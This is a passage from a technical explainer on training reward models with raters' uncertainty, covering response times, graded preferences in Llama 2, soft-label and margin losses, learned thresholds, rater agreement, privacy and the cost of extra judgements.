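In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as plain Bradley-Terry to predict choices equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues gave the simulated raters different speeds, which badly hurt a rival method that converted response times directly into values. But they had built a link between response time and preference into the simulations.

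On MultiPref, real response times didn't help. The researchers trained reward models with several signs of strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models:

| Sign of a strong preference | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| The rater's own label, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

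Response times were no better than random numbers, and the gain from the raters' own labels was not statistically significant. Only agreement between raters clearly helped. With it, the reward model matched plain Bradley-Terry using about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four raters instead of one. That is nearly three times as many judgements in total, so the method saves money only if a developer has already collected the extra judgements.

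### Reading time, fatigue and habit

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's long form obscured the link between response time and preference strength. The recorded time covered the whole task, including the questions about truthfulness and the written reasons. A rater with a strong preference may have had more to write and so taken longer, which would make the strongest preferences look weak.

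Reading time makes response time harder to interpret, even on a short form. Long answers take longer to read whatever the rater thinks of them. Grouping answers by length removes only part of this effect, because a dense proof takes longer to read than a recipe with the same number of words. Logging the time between the end of reading and the click would be better, but it would miss some of the judgment process because raters usually form an opinion while they read.

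Tired raters may slow down, or may start clicking quickly to finish. In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) proposes assigning items according to raters' past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and reports that this reduces labelling errors. Mortágua simulated all the raters and set fatigue to reduce their performance, so the thesis shows what a developer could gain if fatigue were known and had that effect, but not how much real raters tire or how to measure their fatigue.

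Habit can cause more serious errors in ResponseRank. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer without reading is very fast, and so is a rater with no opinion who guesses at once. If a careful rater answers this way on a few items late in the day, those answers will rank as the rater's strongest preferences. Practice has a milder effect. Raters speed up as they learn the form, so their later answers look more decisive. Grouping answers by session would reduce this effect but make the groups smaller.

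Even a careful rater may answer quickly only because the difference is easy to see, as with a spelling mistake, so response time is misleading for the same pairs that mislead the Bradley-Terry formula.

Other behaviour in logs has similar limits. In PRISM-X, the model that participants wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

### The privacy cost

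Raters can decline to answer a survey question, and PRISM offered "Prefer not to say" for its demographic questions. But they may not know that anyone is timing them. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments not designed to study response times usually have time stamps from which researchers can recover them. An old dataset can therefore show how long someone took to answer a question about abortion.

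Removing names doesn't eliminate the privacy risk to raters. PRISM replaced identities with codes, checked the text for personal details and banned attempts to identify people, but it acknowledges that risks remain because the conversations are sensitive. Combinations of details can also identify someone, since a dataset may include only one pharmacist who was born in Hungary and lives in Chile. Records of speed and fatigue carry a further risk for paid raters, because the company that holds the records may also decide who gets more work.

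People seem to mind this kind of collection more than direct questions. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of different ways of tailoring a chatbot to them on a 100-point scale. Methods that used their stated preferences or ratings averaged 74, while methods that inferred preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 53. Using physiological responses or psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable. Professional raters might feel differently, since these participants were thinking about their own chatbots.

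Developers can limit the personal data they keep about raters. ResponseRank needs a rater's identity only to group the comparisons, so a developer can delete it once the software has ranked them. To estimate a rater's reliability, a developer needs a code that links the rater's answers, but doesn't need their name, age or religion. Checking whether a group of raters resembles the public requires details such as age and religion, but a developer can store these as totals for the group, separately from anyone's answers.

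## Training a reward model on uncertain answers

A record of a rater's doubt changes the trained model only if the training formula uses it, and ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't. For each comparison, it takes the difference d between the reward of the chosen answer and the reward of the rejected one, and gives the reward model a penalty, called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

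The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal rewards, 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 0.01 if it is higher by 5. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, whether the rater checked every fact or guessed, until the effect of other comparisons offsets this.

### Four ways to use a rater's doubt

Developers can change the formula in four ways:

| Method | Loss for one comparison | What the developer has to set |
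|---|---|---|
| Filtering | $-\log \sigma(d)$ if the rater was sure enough, otherwise nothing | The cut-off |
| Weighting | $-w \log \sigma(d)$ | A weight w for each level of confidence or strength |
| Soft label | $-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$ | The probability p that the chosen answer is better |
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(d - m)$ | A margin m for each level of strength |

Giving a comparison a weight of 3 has the same effect as showing it to the reward model three times, as Wang and colleagues point out. Filtering is weighting with only the weights 0 and 1. If one rater chooses A with a weight of 3 and another chooses B with a weight of 1, the total loss is lowest when A's reward is higher than B's by log 3, or about 1.1. But if nobody chooses B, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, even if the weight is tiny.

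A margin works as it does between Papadimitriou and Brown's tiers: the chosen answer needs a larger lead to reach the same loss.

The soft-label loss has an extra term that grows when the model is too sure of the rater's choice. It is the only one of the four losses that can penalize the reward gap in a single comparison for being too large as well as too small.

### The gap that fits a stated probability

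As d increases, the soft-label loss changes at the rate σ(d) − p. The loss falls while σ(d) is below p and rises once σ(d) is above it, so it is lowest where the two are equal. Solving σ(d) = p gives:

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is 60% sure produces a target gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' reward scores. At 75% the target is 1.1, at 90% it is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. If the model already scores A 2 points above B and the rater is only 60% sure of A, training narrows the gap. A reward model won't hit each target exactly, because the same parameters have to fit thousands of other comparisons.

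These targets are harmful if the developer treats confidence as strength of preference. The rater who is 99% sure about the misspelt email produces a reward gap of 4.6 for the spelling, while the rater who is 75% sure about the child's medicine produces a gap of only 1.1 for the dose. A language model trained on these rewards would gain about four times as much reward by fixing the spelling as by fixing the dose.

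The reverse error is to treat strength of preference as confidence. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Gunter and colleagues that turns four grades of preference into soft labels, for example 95% for "significantly better", 85% for "better", 75% for "slightly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". Suppose a pharmacist is 99% sure that answer A is slightly better, and another rater is 60% sure that answer B is significantly better. The soft labels would put the chance that A is better at 75% for the pharmacist and 5% for the other rater. The average is 40%, so the reward model would learn to score B 0.4 higher than A. If training used the raters' actual confidence instead, the chances would be 99% and 40%, which average about 70%, and the model would learn to score A 0.8 higher than B.

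The same conversion is less harmful when raters don't conflict. It turns the four grades into gaps of about 0.6, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9, which increase with the strength of the preference. But it mistakenly applies no discount when a rater states a strong preference but is unsure about it.

There is a simple fix if the form asks raters for both their confidence, p, and the strength of their preference. The developer can multiply the strength by 2p − 1 and fit the reward gap between the two answers to the result by squared error, as Whitfill and Slocum do with prices. If the difference in dose has a strength of 8 and the difference in spelling has a strength of 1, the target gap is 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the medicine question and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for the email. This works only if raters can give both numbers sensibly.

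### Llama 2's four grades

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) was an early large-scale use of graded answers. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way and trained its helpfulness reward model with a margin for each grade. It tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that the rater had chosen:

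| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Accuracy rose by half a percentage point overall and by up to 1.6 points for pairs with the clearest differences, where Meta considered accuracy most important for improving the chatbot.

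As a side effect, margins also made the reward model's scores more extreme and split them into two clusters. Larger margins made the split worse. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes.

Llama 2's method took into account how strongly raters preferred one response, but not whether they were unsure. "Unsure" ratings were given a margin of 0, which is the same as ordinary training, so training still pushed the two rewards apart as if the rater had made a firm choice. These ratings became more common as the chatbot improved, presumably because raters more often saw two good responses.

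Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Raters still chose from four grades, but the developers trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". For some prompts, raters also edited the chosen answer to improve it, producing a third answer that ranked above both originals.

Most developers use even less of this information. The most common practice is to reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected", according to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

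### Later training on human grades

Wang and colleagues compared three of the formulas on the same 6,766 pairs, which human raters had graded from "slightly better" to "much better". The reward model trained with weights of 1, 2 and 3 scored 92.7% on RewardBench, while the models trained the ordinary way and with margins each scored 91.5%.

That gain didn't clearly carry over to chatbots. When the researchers applied the same three formulas to direct preference optimization, the chatbots scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard with weights, 52.6 with margins and 52.8 with neither. The margins of error were nearly three points.

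A problem with weights and margins is that developers have to guess how much "slightly better" is worth. Afsharrad and colleagues let the reward model learn this from the data. They divide the line of possible reward differences into seven segments, one for each grade from "B is much better" to "A is much better". If a segment runs from l to u, the probability that a rater gives that grade is:

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(u - d) - \sigma(l - d)$$

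Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on A's side and -0.5, -1.5 and -3 on B's side. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula gives a 12% chance of "much better", 26% for "better", 24% for "slightly better", 20% for a tie and 18% for the grades that favour B. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the raters' actual grades as probable as possible.

For the top grade, this loss is identical to the margin loss, with the threshold as the margin. For "slightly better", it also penalizes a gap that is too large, whereas Llama 2's margins set only a minimum gap.

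Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on two sets of human grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weighting | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds (mirrored) | 78.5% | 63.8% |

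Learned thresholds did best on average, but mirrored thresholds came first in only seven of the twelve comparisons. Soft labels did worst. The developer made them by assigning a probability to each grade of strength, so the result shows little about soft labels based on stated confidence.

The main comparison leaves out ordinary training, so it can't show how much any use of grades helps. The researchers compared learned thresholds with ordinary training for only one model, where learned thresholds reduced the errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. When the model was wrong, the wrong answer's average lead also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5, but this may partly reflect a change in the scale of the rewards. The method penalises large thresholds because training could otherwise keep reducing the loss by scaling up all the rewards and thresholds. This penalty also tends to keep the rewards small, so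 a fair comparison would divide each lead by the model's typical gap between rewards.

The reward model with learned thresholds predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 test pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. The best of the reward models trained in other ways, with thresholds added afterwards, came within one grade for only 48.7%. But in Wang and colleagues' figures for HelpSteer2, about 55% of pairs are ties or slight preferences. Always answering "tie" would therefore have come within one grade more often than any model given its thresholds afterwards, so those models are a weak baseline.

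Afsharrad and colleagues also simulated raters' mistakes. Shifting every grade by one level did almost no harm, because the thresholds can adjust to a consistent shift. But real raters shift their grades by different amounts, and the method uses one set of thresholds for all of them. Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones did no harm either, and the model still learned something useful when half were random.

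### Uncertainty from simulations and models

Much of the work on soft labels does not use raters' own statements of uncertainty. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to collect such statements, but they tested their method with simulated ones. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. The soft label is then 0.75, which corresponds to a target reward gap of 1.1 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

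Individual raters can misjudge the population's opinion, as long as they are right on average. For a pair where 80% prefer A, ideally 60% of raters using a form with a tie option would choose A and 40% would choose a tie, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that under this condition finer grades reduce the risk of fitting noise. Raters who systematically overstate agreement on hard pairs would break the condition.

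For the experiment, a large reward model supplied the probability that one answer was better. Software then rounded it at random to five, three or two levels, in a way that kept the average correct. The researchers trained two small reward models on the results and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
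| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option produced about 70% of the possible gain. The simulated answers were designed to meet the averaging condition, so the gain would probably be smaller with people's answers.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Replacing between a quarter and three quarters of the pairs with ties changed the RewardBench scores by less than two points, with no clear pattern. Training only on ties gave scores of 44% and 49%, no better than guessing, because a model that gives every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly.

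An older way to include ties is a formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

$$P(A \text{ better}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \lambda e^{r(B)}}$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probabilities that A wins and that B wins. With λ = 2, equally good answers tie a third of the time, and answers whose scores differ by 2 tie 15% of the time. *TODO* (2024) builds on this model to train language models directly on preferences with ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues prefer a soft label of 0.5, partly because extending the formula to five grades would add parameters that are hard to tune. Afsharrad and colleagues' learned thresholds are in effect that extension, and training finds them without tuning by hand. With three grades and mirrored thresholds, their formula is the same as the one with λ.

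Other methods get the numbers from existing scores or from AI. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows how to turn two answers' ratings into a soft label by using the difference in ratings as the target difference in reward. Ratings of 5 and 2 give a target gap of 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from an AI judge: ask it repeatedly and average the choices, ask it for a number, or read the probabilities it assigns to each choice. It notes that expensive human annotation often supplies only one choice per pair, in which case its method becomes ordinary direct preference optimization.

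*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's own confidence, to avoid the cost of human grades. But if the reward model is confidently wrong about a medicine, its margins won't reflect a rater's doubts.

### Training on pairs that divide raters

Stiennon and colleagues found that their low-confidence answers did more good than harm, contrary to the assumption behind filtering out hesitant answers. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same collection of summaries to study agreement among raters, which is related to confidence but distinct from it.

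Researchers made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, using only pairs that more than one rater had judged. One set contained the pairs with the highest rater agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement, and one a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested the models on 1,267 other comparisons. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set the least accurate.

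The sets also taught different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
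| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The researchers then used the reward models to train a small summarising model. The balanced set again gave the best results, measured by overlap with reference summaries. They think models learn mostly superficial signs of quality from pairs with near-total agreement. Software could create and label such obvious pairs, leaving raters to judge the difficult ones.

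The low-agreement set probably did badly because its labels were close to random. In one of the paper's examples, 11 raters chose one summary and 11 chose the other, so recording either as the winner would be arbitrary. A soft label of 50% would have taught the model that the two are equally good. Gooding and Mansoor didn't test soft labels, so their result is a reason not to train only on contested pairs with firm labels, and a weaker reason to discard those pairs. Even with soft labels, a set of only contested pairs would have the same problem as a set of ties.

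Pairs with an obvious winner add little because comparisons are most informative between items of similar quality, under both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey gives the information as proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. This product is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 when p is 99%. If a rater hesitates because they don't know the subject, however, their answer is much less informative.

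The study is small and covers only summaries. The random set was much like the balanced one, so the difference between their results deserves less weight than the failure of the low-agreement set.

### Inferring a trainer's uncertainty without asking

A developer can also estimate uncertainty from the pattern of a person's feedback. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, did this with people who trained a system by pressing "good", "bad" or nothing. Earlier methods assumed that people approve only of the best action, apart from occasional mistakes. He, Chen and An assume that approval falls off gradually with distance from it:

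$$P(\text{good}) = \mu\, e^{-(a - a^*)^2 / 2s^2}$$

Here a is the system's action, a* is the action the person prefers, μ is how often they approve of the preferred action, and s is how gradually approval declines as a moves away from a*. If μ is 0.9 and s is 1, the person approves 90% of the time at the preferred action, 55% one step away and 12% two steps away. If s is 2, they approve 55% of the time two steps away. A similar formula gives the probability of "bad", and the remaining probability is the chance of no feedback.

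After each response, the software finds the preferred actions that best explain the feedback so far, given its current estimate of s. It then adjusts s so that the predicted decline in approval fits the observed one.

The researchers tested the method on a lamp with ten brightness levels. Forty students trained it for reading, watching videos and talking. The method needed 5.96 steps per situation on average, compared with 8.21 for an earlier method that also models feedback habits. When people set the brightness themselves, they needed 7.85 steps, because they often overshot and had to compare similar levels. In another experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats, and the method again learned faster than the methods it was compared with.

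The estimated s mixes doubt with tolerance. Someone may approve of two neighbouring brightness levels because they can't decide between them, or because they are happy with both. The method also needs repeated feedback in the same situation and actions that lie on a line. Chatbot answers don't lie on a line, and a rater usually sees each pair once. Each person also gets only a single s, which can't show which answers that person was unsure about.

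### The price of a second rater

A developer with extra money can ask each rater for more information or hire more raters. Gooding and Mansoor cite data from Stiennon and colleagues in which taking the most common choice of three raters, instead of one rater's choice, raised agreement from 72% to 77% but tripled the work.

The value of a confidence question depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose raters choose the better answer 75% of the time overall, half the pairs are easier than the rest, and every rater finds the same pairs hard. The rater's confidence shows which kind of pair it is, and different raters make independent mistakes on it. The information formula for choices that are right with a given probability then gives these values, in bits per pair:

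| What the developer collects | Right 95% when sure, 55% when unsure | Right 80% when sure, 70% when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| One choice with confidence | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Choices from two raters | 0.28 | 0.33 |

A rater's confidence adds more information than a second rater if it separates answers well, but if it separates them poorly, it adds about 5% to the information from one choice, while a second rater adds about 75%.

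If a comparison takes a minute and a confidence button takes five seconds, the button adds 8% to the cost, which is well worth paying in the first case and slightly wasteful in the second. Collins and colleagues' probability form took about 30 seconds longer than a single label, which would add half to the cost of a one-minute comparison. A developer can tell which case applies by adding the button to a few hundred items with known answers.

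If the second rater judged a new pair instead, that choice would add another 0.19 bits, for a total of 0.38, which is more than two choices on the same pair provide in either case. A second opinion on the same pair is still needed to measure disagreement about values and to catch raters who are confidently wrong.

Confidence can also show where a second opinion is worth getting, and from whom. On a pair of answers where ordinary raters are right 55% of the time, two of them together provide only 0.014 bits of information, while one specialist who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits.
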